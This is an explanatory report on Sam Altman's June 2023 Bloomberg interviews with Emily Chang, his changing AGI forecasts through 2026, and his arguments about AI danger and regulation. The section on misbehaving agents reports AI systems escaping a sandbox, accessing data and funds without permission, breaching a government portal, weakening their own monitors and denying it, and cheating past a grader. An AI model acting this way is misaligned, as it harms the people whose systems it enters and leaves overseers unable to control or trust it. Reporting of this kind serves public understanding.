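# Sam Altman's 2023 Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang: when AGI would arrive, its dangers, and the board's power to fire him

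## The interview: what was recorded, when, and what was broadcast

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, talked twice with the journalist Emily Chang at the Bloomberg Technology Summit, a one-day conference in San Francisco. They talked once on stage and once backstage. Bloomberg released the backstage conversation that August in Chang's interview series The Circuit. Between them, the two conversations touched on the future of AI, its dangers and the power of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, which the board used five months later. Readers can easily mistake the two conversations for a single interview, or confuse them with an earlier episode of The Circuit about OpenAI in which Altman does not appear.

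### Altman and OpenAI in June 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger language model, in March 2023. By the time of the summit, investors valued the company at more than $27 billion and Microsoft had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's news report of the stage interview, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is 'most important step yet'*. OpenAI was due to spend much of Microsoft's money on Microsoft's own cloud computers, which it used to train and run its models.

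Altman was 38 and had earlier run Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that backs young companies. He held no shares in OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023), which Fortune published on the day of the summit. OpenAI had an unusual structure in which a nonprofit's directors, including Altman, could dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit controlled a subsidiary that could pay investors and employees a limited profit. In an interview for TIME's *The Leadership Brief*, Altman said the nonprofit had "full control" of that subsidiary.

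By then, Altman was also a political figure. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that government intervention would be critical as AI systems grew more powerful (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023). He spent four weeks of May and June on a world tour. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) lists 25 cities in 22 countries on six continents, with meetings that ranged from users and developers to heads of state. SMU, a university in Singapore, counted at least 1,000 listeners at his stop there on 13 June. A day earlier, in Tokyo, Altman said the trip had left him "quite optimistic" about global coordination on AI (Reuters, in Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination*, 2023). He repeated the sentiment to Chang backstage ten days later.

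Chang anchored Bloomberg's daily technology programme for more than a decade before leaving it in November 2022. In 2023 she launched The Circuit, which Bloomberg Originals releases as video and as a podcast.

### What OpenAI means by AGI

Checking a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a definition of the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording dates back to April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted it from the new charter. The definition is fairly demanding. It excludes a chatbot that gives expert answers but needs a person to steer each step of a job, a program that beats everyone at only one trade, and a program that merely equals human workers. The charter's only statement on timing is that the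 timeline to AGI "remains uncertain".

Looser definitions of AGI were also in use. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the term for AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. In her report from the summit, Robison described AGI as the point at which computers become as capable as humans, a lower bar than outperforming them. A system could meet one of these definitions but not another. The charter's definition is the most exact, and this report uses "AGI" in that sense unless otherwise noted. Altman has since published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they are more concerned with power and the present than the 2018 charter was.

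### The three recordings

On 16 June 2023, six days before the summit, Chang released a 55-minute podcast episode of The Circuit, *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT* (2023). She visited the company's San Francisco building for it, but her guests were Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Reid Hoffman, an early backer and former board member. Altman does not take part. The episode is easy to confuse with the Altman interview because Chang tends to return to the same questions. She asked Murati about a "good future" and a "bad future" for AI, and backstage she asked Altman for the odds of each. The episode's remarks on human extinction are Murati's, not Altman's. Hoffman's presence adds to the confusion because he also followed Altman on stage at the summit.

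The stage interview took place on Thursday 22 June. Bloomberg (2023) scheduled it for 8:45 in the morning, straight after the opening remarks, and the next panel for 9:05, so it ran for about twenty minutes. Altman spoke first because he had to reach Washington by evening for a White House dinner with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Robison's *The unstoppable craze of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023) reports that Bloomberg rearranged the day around him, and that speakers on the next panel joked that he had "already left the building". Bloomberg's first news report, published by Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI's Altman Says 'There Are Many Ways' AI Could Go Wrong* (2023), bears a time stamp equivalent to 10:58 in San Francisco, less than two hours after the scheduled end. Bloomberg's video *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2023) contains the full conversation, and the podcast Bloomberg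 Tech listed an Altman interview in its edition from the summit.

The backstage interview came out eight weeks later as part of an episode subtitled "Dawn of the AI Wars". The video appeared on 17 August and the podcast on 18 August. The first and longer part of the 29-minute podcast, The Circuit's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), features Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Chang then introduces Altman, explaining that she caught up with him backstage at the summit on his return from the tour. She gives no date, but only 22 June fits, because the summit lasted one day and Altman left for Washington that same day.

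Nadella was not present for Altman's interview. His own was probably taped in the spring, since Chang asked him about the recent collapse of three banks and he spoke of GPT-4's launch as fresh news. Pairing the two interviews has misled at least one summariser. Recall's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), a machine-made digest of the video, has Altman and Nadella discussing ethics together. The pairing also matters for the question of AGI, because the podcast's only mention of the term is Nadella's remark that current systems are nowhere near it.

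### Where the exchange about the board belongs

The best-known moment of the two conversations came on stage, when Chang asked why anyone should trust Altman and he mentioned in his answer that the board could fire him. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* prints the answer as one of seven quotations from the Thursday-morning session. The podcast transcript contains nothing like it, and the backstage talk there ends with the prospects of startups.

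The video of the August episode probably includes the exchange. A viewer commenting on Bloomberg Originals' *Satya Nadella & Sam Altman* (2023) praised "Sam's final words" about not trusting a company or a person, and added a line about decentralising the board. Recall's machine-generated summary of the video ends with a heading on trust and governance. This is thin evidence, but the two sources agree on the subject and that it came at the end.

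Either Bloomberg's editors closed the video with a clip from the stage, or Altman gave much the same answer backstage and the podcast's editors cut it. The wording makes a stage clip more likely. Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*, published after the board dismissed him in November 2023, quotes an answer that matches Fast Company Middle East's almost word for word. The quote adds a sentence about making the board more democratic over time, an idea that also appears in Recall's digest. But the magazine identifies its source only as an interview with Bloomberg, so the match is only suggestive. The difference between the video and the podcast matters because anyone who searches the podcast's text for the remark will find nothing and may conclude that Altman never made it, although the video had some 888,000 views on one copy of its YouTube page.

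### Subjects and tone

On stage, Chang pressed Altman on whether future AI might threaten humanity, why he would not stop, what rules he wanted, whether models are biased, and what he stood to gain without shares. He was earnest for most of the interview and sharp once, when he called the charge that OpenAI wanted regulation to protect its lead "intellectually dishonest". He also joked about taking a single share so that nobody would ask about his equity again, and about watching a cage fight between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

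The backstage talk is lighter and quicker, with several answers only a sentence or two long. Chang asked about Altman's travel routine (no meditation or yoga, he said, and almost no exercise), the hundred or so pages of handwritten notes he brought home, and his use of ChatGPT to translate on the road and help with his own writing. She teased him about his bunker and a future spent on the beach eating bonbons. He told her that he found emotional attachment to chatbots strange and did not want it for himself, that OpenAI was not for sale, and that children should still learn to code. He was wary of predictions, which he said are "very easy to get wrong".

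Some subjects came up in both places, and a quotation on any of them could belong to either recording:

| Subject | On stage | Backstage |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | His criticism comes "from a good place" | They talk sometimes; Chang should ask Musk why he attacks OpenAI |
| China | Altman doubts that cooperation is impossible | He spoke there remotely and has poor information on its progress |
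| Rules and testing | Certification above a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which special rules would begin | World leaders and the need for global regulation; safety tests and outside audits as the real "kill switch" |
| Benefits | Education, medicine, science, an end to poverty | Much cheaper intelligence and energy within a decade, and a fairer world |
| Future risk | A later model might be dangerous even if GPT-4 is not | A good outcome is very likely, but he will not give a number |

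### How reliable the wording is

The written record of the stage interview is fragmentary. Bloomberg's programme page offered a live transcription and promised a final one after the event, but it now contains only that promise. The fullest written source is Fast Company Middle East, whose seven quotations total about 600 words. A twenty-minute conversation at an ordinary pace runs to something like 3,000 words, so roughly four fifths of the interview is missing, and the journalist chose the rest for being quotable.

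Published quotations from the interview don't always match word for word. In Fast Company Middle East's version, Altman calls having enough money "not an idea that's easy to get across to people". Robison and Bloomberg's own reporters both have "not something that is easy to get across to other people". The meaning is the same, but someone edited or misheard the words. Cuts are a more serious problem. Fast Company Middle East marks some with dots, but it omits the sentence about a more democratic board without marking the cut. Analytics India Magazine places that sentence in the middle of the answer on trust.

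The podcast has a transcript of the whole broadcast conversation, but its mistakes suggest that a machine produced it. "Probability of doing" must be "probability of doom", a common phrase among AI researchers for the chance of catastrophe. "Google? Indeed? Mind?" is Google and DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns. Chang's comment on whether those rivals had already won appears as "they clearly have it", where the context calls for "they clearly haven't". The transcript also splits Altman's lines between two speaker labels and Chang's among several, so readers have to work out who is talking from what is said. It covers only what the editors kept, and the length of the unedited backstage conversation is unknown.

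Dates in the sources can also be misleading. Pringle (2024), in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*, dates Altman's remarks about the board to spring 2023, but the best-documented instance is from 22 June. OpenAI's website gives 22 June as the submission date of Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), but that testimony was for the 16 May hearing and is unrelated to the summit.

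Several reporters heard Altman say the same things on the same morning, so the general account of what he said is reliable. Arguments that depend on a single word, or on his not mentioning something, are weaker. Neither the podcast transcript nor any of the press quotations contains a date for AGI. This is good evidence that he gave none in the backstage interview as broadcast. The evidence is weaker for the stage interview, but it still strongly suggests that he gave none, because a date from the head of OpenAI would have made headlines and none of the reporters in the room reported one.

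## When AGI would arrive: what Altman said and what has happened since

There is no record of Altman giving Chang a date for AGI, but four of his remarks relate to how fast AI would advance and what it would bring. He made one of them on stage, when Chang asked whether future models might threaten humanity. "We are on an exponential curve, and a relatively steep one", he said, according to Fast Company Middle East, adding that people are bad at judging such curves because their ancestors rarely had to judge them. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it doubles each year, it is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, but a person who projects the first year's gain in a straight line expects it to be only 11 times larger. Altman didn't specify what was growing, or at what rate.

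The other three remarks come from the backstage interview. When Chang asked how ChatGPT had changed his own behaviour, Altman listed small uses and said he could see a path to it becoming "my super assistant for all of my cognitive work". She later asked whether AI should stay out of any part of life. He predicted that it would touch most parts and that some would stay surprisingly unchanged, but warned that such predictions are easy to get wrong. Later still, while explaining why he expected a fairer world, he gave his broadest view of the next decade, which was that the costs of intelligence and energy would both come "way way down". He attached no similar warning to that forecast.

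Nadella had already told podcast listeners, more bluntly, that the technology was not "anyway close to AGI" and that no runaway AI was near either, according to The Circuit's transcript. He was arguing that people overstated the risks of the new chatbots and understated their benefits. His remark doesn't strictly contradict Altman's, because a technology can improve very quickly and still have a long way to go. Nadella was describing the systems of early 2023, while Altman was talking about where they were heading.

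### Which remarks can be marked right or wrong

A forecast can be scored as right or wrong if it names an event and a deadline. The event has to be clear enough for an optimist and a sceptic to agree on whether it happened. A probability also helps, because it shows whether the forecaster thought the event slightly more likely than not or nearly certain. With enough forecasts from one person, a scorer can check whether the events they rated at 70 percent happened about 70 percent of the time.

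| Remark | Event | Deadline | Probability | Scorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is on a steep exponential curve | None; no quantity or rate | None | None | No |
| ChatGPT is on a path to being a "super assistant" | Help with all his cognitive work, to no stated standard | None | None | No |
| Intelligence and energy will become far cheaper | Both costs fall, by an unstated amount | About June 2033 | None | In part |
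| AI will touch most of life | "Most aspects", with unnamed exceptions | None | None | No |
| Nadella: the technology is not close to AGI | None; describes the present | None | None | No |

Only the forecast about costs has a deadline. It also concerns two things that economists can measure, so readers can at least check whether each is rising or falling.

### The cost of intelligence and energy

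Measuring the cost of intelligence means comparing what the same level of ability costs at different times. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $60 for a million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which performed comparably to the original GPT-4 on many tests, at 60 cents per million. The price of a 500-token answer therefore fell from 3 cents to 0.03 cents, a hundredfold drop in sixteen months.

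Costs continued to fall in 2026, at least in individual cases. Latent Space's news digest *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) cites the software company Databricks as reporting that GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 10 percent higher than GLM-5.2 on one benchmark at a tenth of the cost. A single benchmark can overstate a model's ability, but the saving would still be large if the score were somewhat inflated.

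Cheaper models don't necessarily lower users' bills. The price of a given ability can fall sharply while the most advanced work stays expensive, because users spend the savings on longer reasoning or on many copies of a model working together. Altman said in December 2026 that the next models would make their discoveries with "a ton of compute".

Energy has become more expensive so far, at least as measured by US electricity prices. According to the US Energy Information Administration, households paid an average of about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023, 16.5 cents in 2024 and just over 17 cents in 2025. That is a rise of roughly 8 percent in two years, somewhat faster than consumer prices in general. Altman's forecast runs to 2033, and new power plants take years to build, so the rise doesn't refute it. But unlike the other half of the forecast, this half will come true only if the current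 trend reverses.

In June 2025, Altman argued in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, that as data centre construction became automated, the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He put the energy used by an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.006 cents of electricity, or some 17,000 queries to the dollar. The 3-cent GPT-4 answer of 2023 cost about 500 times as much as that electricity, and the GPT-4o mini answer about five times as much. These ratios are rough, since Altman's energy figure isn't specific to either model and data centres often pay less for electricity than households do. Energy prices matter more as models get cheaper, because a doubling of electricity prices would barely have changed the price of a 3-cent answer but would nearly double the price of one that cost little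 more than its electricity.

In the same essay Altman placed abundant intelligence and energy "in the 2030s", which could mean as late as 2039, extending the 2023 forecast by up to six years. By October 2025 he was discussing energy as the binding constraint on building chips, according to the episode notes of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

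### How Altman's dates sharpened

Altman had put a rough date on advanced AI before he met Chang. In May 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post about governing superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than AGI. They called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. This was a tentative claim, and Altman stayed cautious for the rest of the year. In October a journalist who had interviewed him and Murati wrote, in an account carried by OODA Loop (2023), that neither would give a concrete time for AGI, and added only "Maybe within the next 10 years?" In January 2024 Altman told Bill Gates that AI would stay on a very steep improvement curve for at least five or ten years, according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'*.

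That September, in an essay called *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". The phrase covers a wide range of dates. Counting from publication, 2,000 days is March 2030 and 5,000 is June 2038. Fortune (2025) made it unclear when he wrote the phrase by combining it with a blog post from the following January.

Over the next few months Altman spoke about AGI itself. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* took that year from his interview with Y Combinator, in which he called the path to AGI "basically clear". If he meant 2025 as a forecast, he was wrong, because in early 2026 he was still saying that AGI needed further breakthroughs. The journalist Alex Heath reported that in December 2024 Altman told a New York Times conference that AGI would come sooner than most people thought but would "matter much less". He expected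 a long period between AGI and superintelligence, with many of the dangers in the later part.

Altman made two firmer statements in January 2025. He wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME quoted him as writing that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Quartz reported that he also told Bloomberg AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's new presidential term, which ends on 20 January 2029. That forecast specified an event, a deadline and a rough probability, and was far more definite than anything he is known to have told Chang in their talks nineteen months earlier.

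In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot, according to Fortune (2025).

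OpenAI then set two targets for its own research, an assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* describes the second as a system able to deliver larger research projects on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, met the first target.

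Altman's statements about AGI were less consistent in 2026. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI still required many medium-sized breakthroughs, as quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, techyes' copy of a Verge post. Nadella again disagreed, saying AGI was not "anywhere close", according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, a secondary compilation. If the quotation is accurate, Nadella's view had hardly changed in three years, although the models had become far stronger.

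Altman gave the most precise date that August, in the interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026) in TIME. He said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Reports differ on how firmly he put it. Latent Space reported that he estimated OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December, while the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.ua wrote in *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* that the company *may* create such a system by then.

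Between May 2023 and August 2026, Altman's longest estimate of the wait fell from ten years to about four months. The event he predicted also became harder for outsiders to verify. Anyone could in principle test whether AI exceeds experts in most fields, but only people inside OpenAI can examine an internal system, and only Altman can decide what he would call it.

Altman also began to describe the present in terms of the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that the singularity had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also quotes an expert who disagreed. But he contradicted this on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, saying "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says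 the singularity is near*). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed threshold, and that many researchers doubt a sudden takeoff is close because computing power, energy and the complexity of the real world all limit it.

On the same podcast, Altman said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but that he could now say nothing confident about 2029, according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). This fits what he told Chang about exponential curves, but it is in some tension with his own forecast of AGI by January 2029.

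### What models could do in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a model that works directly inside other software. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement. Astra is recognisably the "super assistant" of 2023, although Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear how well it would handle such work outside demonstrations without critical errors.

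Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because a proof is either valid or not. Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a Russian translation of the TIME article, describes an August demonstration in which 16 AI systems divided a hard problem among themselves, coordinated their work and assembled a proof. By October, OpenAI's internal experiments had extended to proving problems such as Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman discussed these experiments with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). The December podcast covered a swarm of 10,000 agents that worked without a leader and completed a proof people had been unable to finish.

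These results show that Altman was right on two forecasts. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026, and it did. He also expected models by 2030 that could do what people cannot, and a proof that mathematicians had failed to find is a fair example, more than three years early. Altman's account changed quickly over the year. In August he told TIME that Astra would be the first model to truly invent something, and by December he was calling current models "obviously capable of net new discovery".

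Progress was slower wherever the work depended on the physical world. Sanders cites rentosertib, a lung-disease drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. The company dosed the first patient in a trial in September 2026. The trial needs 320 patients and 52 weeks, however quickly a model can design a molecule. Altman acknowledged on the podcast that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is scarce.

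### Whether AGI has arrived

Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked if this was the model that heralded AGI, he answered only "I think it might be about this model". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) omitted that hedge and described the launch as the start of the AGI era. Altman had been more restrained the day before. He promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios (2026), but did not call any of them AGI.

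People at OpenAI disagreed about how close they were to AGI. TIME reported on 26 August that the company estimated it was 80 percent of the way there. Eight days later, Brockman said he believed AGI had arrived. Earlier in August, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had argued in a published conversation that society might already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*). All three positions can be sincere because they rest on different ideas of what AGI is.

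The charter's definition is the hardest to satisfy. Proving a theorem doesn't meet it, because mathematicians do only a small share of the economy's work. To show that Astra qualified, OpenAI would need to compare it, working without human direction, with human workers across a broad range of occupations. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition. Much paid work is also physical, such as nursing, building and repair, and Altman's own schedule had robots arriving in 2027 at the earliest. Someone who counts only computer work could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

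Other tests give different answers. TIME's article from January 2025 explained AGI through examples of generality, such as running a complex coding project from start to finish or writing a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A model could plausibly do the first but not the second. Tech Trenches cites reports that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but it also depends on the number of customers and on how far competition drives down prices, so a merely useful product could reach the threshold while a brilliant one missed it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the commentator Siegler (2026) summed up the company's own answer about Astra as "yes-ish".

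In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's scale of progress had five levels and that each would count as AGI to some people, PYMNTS reported. In the same conversation, he described a reasoning test called the ARC-AGI challenge as "a North Star toward AGI". An OpenAI model had just scored 87.5 percent on the test, above the pass mark of 85, but more than a year later Altman still said that AGI required further breakthroughs.

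Altman's forecast to TIME expires on 31 December 2026. Neither Sanders nor Stanciuc reports him declaring on the December podcast that OpenAI had the system he forecast. If he declares before the deadline that OpenAI has it, he will have met the forecast on the terms he chose, but outsiders will still have no way to tell whether the system meets the charter's terms.

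## Danger and misuse: what Altman expected and what followed

Altman did not tell Chang that AI was safe. On stage he made a case for building it despite the danger, which Fast Company Middle East preserves in his answers to two of her questions, one about the threat to humanity and one about why he would not stop. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 does not threaten humanity's survival.
2. AI is improving exponentially and people judge such growth badly, so nobody can be sure that a much later model, which he called "GPT-9", will be as harmless.
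3. Even a small chance of a very bad outcome "deserves attention".
4. The benefits justify going on, as long as people manage the risk.

The third step depends on how much is at stake. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.1 percent chance to 8 million. Altman gave no such figures, and "attention" is a mild conclusion to draw from them, since someone could accept his first three steps and decide that OpenAI should stop.

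The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. The benefits Altman listed were better schooling than almost anyone can get today, medical care for the whole world, faster science and an end to poverty. One objection is that a pause would only delay these benefits, while extinction would cancel them. But a delay would also harm people, such as patients who die before a cure arrives, so the objection's strength depends largely on whether a pause would make later models safer. Altman said global regulation could help make AI safe, "which is a better answer than stopping it", according to Bloomberg Law. His case for continuing is therefore much weaker if that regulation never comes.

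Some researchers thought AI was too primitive to justify fears of extinction, and that such fears distracted from bias, racism and disinformation, according to Government Technology's *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Altman agreed with them about GPT-4 but not about the future. A month earlier, he had joined more than 350 executives and researchers in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

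### Comparisons and odds

Backstage, Chang asked whether comparisons with nuclear and biological weapons were overdone. Altman grouped AI with nuclear technology and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. He said in The Circuit that all three have major downsides that people must manage to get the benefits. He expected AI's benefits to exceed anything yet seen and called its potential downside "super bad".

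The comparison fits misuse better than misalignment. Misuse means a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as intended, for example by having it write malicious software. Misalignment means the system itself acts against the wishes of its makers or users. Nuclear material and engineered viruses can escape by accident, but neither can be given an instruction and work out how to carry it out.

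Of the two dangers, Altman clearly addressed only misuse in his recorded remarks to Chang. "We work with dangerous technology that could be used in dangerous ways very frequently", he said on stage. His "GPT-9" remark doesn't specify how the bad outcome would happen. He had been more specific in the Senate that May. In his written testimony, he called OpenAI's systems "still human-directed" and listed banned uses such as malware, fraud and high-volume political campaigning, but he also asked for safeguards against models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", as SecurityWeek reported. By October 2025 he had a third worry, accidental persuasion by AI, which troubled him more than an intentional takeover, according to the episode notes of Conversations with Tyler.

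Chang also asked for the percentage chance of a good future rather than a bad one. Altman answered "very high" but would not give a number, joking that he was not smart enough to join the arguments over precise odds. It was fair to avoid false precision, but a rough range would have been useful. "Very high" could mean 90 percent or 99.9 percent, and a bad future is a hundred times more likely in the first case.

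### The kill switch

Chang brought up the "kill switch", the big red button that would supposedly turn AI off. Altman said he hoped people understood it was a joke. When she asked if he could turn AI off anyway, he said, "Yeah, sure", and explained that OpenAI could shut down its data centres. But he thought the real kill switch was a set of routine practices: safety tests, external audits and red teams, which deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

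Testing should catch a dangerous model before anyone relies on it, but only if the tests trigger the dangerous behaviour. Once the model is in use, cutting the power works only if someone notices the problem in time and the model is still running on machines that OpenAI controls. If the model had copied itself elsewhere, as Altman feared in May, it would keep running after the shutdown.

OpenAI did carry out the kind of testing he described. It spent more than six months on GPT-4 before release, and Altman told the Senate that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had examined whether the model could take certain actions on its own. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists later work with the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo.

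### Misbehaving agents in 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during an evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The company then paused training for two weeks, the closest it is known to have come to using an off switch. Altman now says OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor the model.

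In another episode, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the matter and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company published the first six reports under those rules in mid-September, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

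A month later the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had typically discovered or disclosed them months afterwards. In one, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, but the model went ahead.

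In the hospital data case, OpenAI had a second AI model grade the first one's work, but the grader did not consistently flag the problem. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying that when a grader misses cheating, training rewards it and makes it more likely. OpenAI said it had since improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and widened its monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company also disclosed in October that two agents had weakened the systems that monitored them and that one had denied doing so, behaviour the company could not satisfactorily explain.

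The breach of an Australian government portal had the largest political effect. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. Australians learned of it in September, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The incident may also have compromised three other government systems, according to the same article.

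The nineteen incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because OpenAI has not said how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. A longer list may also mean the company is looking harder. None of the published cases came anywhere near the catastrophe Altman had in mind with "GPT-9". They do show that misalignment had become a practical problem, and that testing and monitoring often failed to reveal it for months, which is too slow for the kind of kill switch he described to Chang.

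### Evidence on misuse

People also misused AI. In November 2025 OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A month later OpenAI warned that its coming models might help attackers exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI had rated its Astra model "critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level.

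Fabricating images and video takes far less skill. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, spoke of more than 20 suicides in one year among young people who feared exposure through pictures. She described both real and AI-made pictures, so the figure does not show how much of the harm involved AI. In the 2026 midterm elections, a campaign ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the candidate never gave. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70 percent of 220 campaign videos that researchers identified as at least partly AI-made did not disclose the use of AI.

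### Certification and the charge of regulatory capture

Altman's remedy in 2023 was to certify companies that train models above a certain capability threshold. They would have to pass safety tests and external audits, as companies do in other industries where safety matters. Small startups and open-source models below a "very high" threshold would be exempt from most regulation. In his Senate testimony, he had gone further and suggested that the government consider requiring licensing or registration for both developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

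He left the threshold undefined, and on stage he described it both as a level of capability and as a scale far beyond any existing model. The difference matters because a regulator can learn the planned size of a training run before it starts, but can measure the model's abilities only once there is something to test. But a rule based on size would miss a smaller model that matched a larger one through better design.

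Critics saw a commercial motive in Altman's call for regulation. Tech.co's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony* describes the suspicion that he wanted to keep rivals from catching up with OpenAI. The May 2023 hearing had added to that suspicion when Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new regulator himself. Altman said he loved his current job but would happily recommend others. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the body meant to supervise it, and a guest on WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark* wondered whether the term still applied if lawmakers simply handed over that control.

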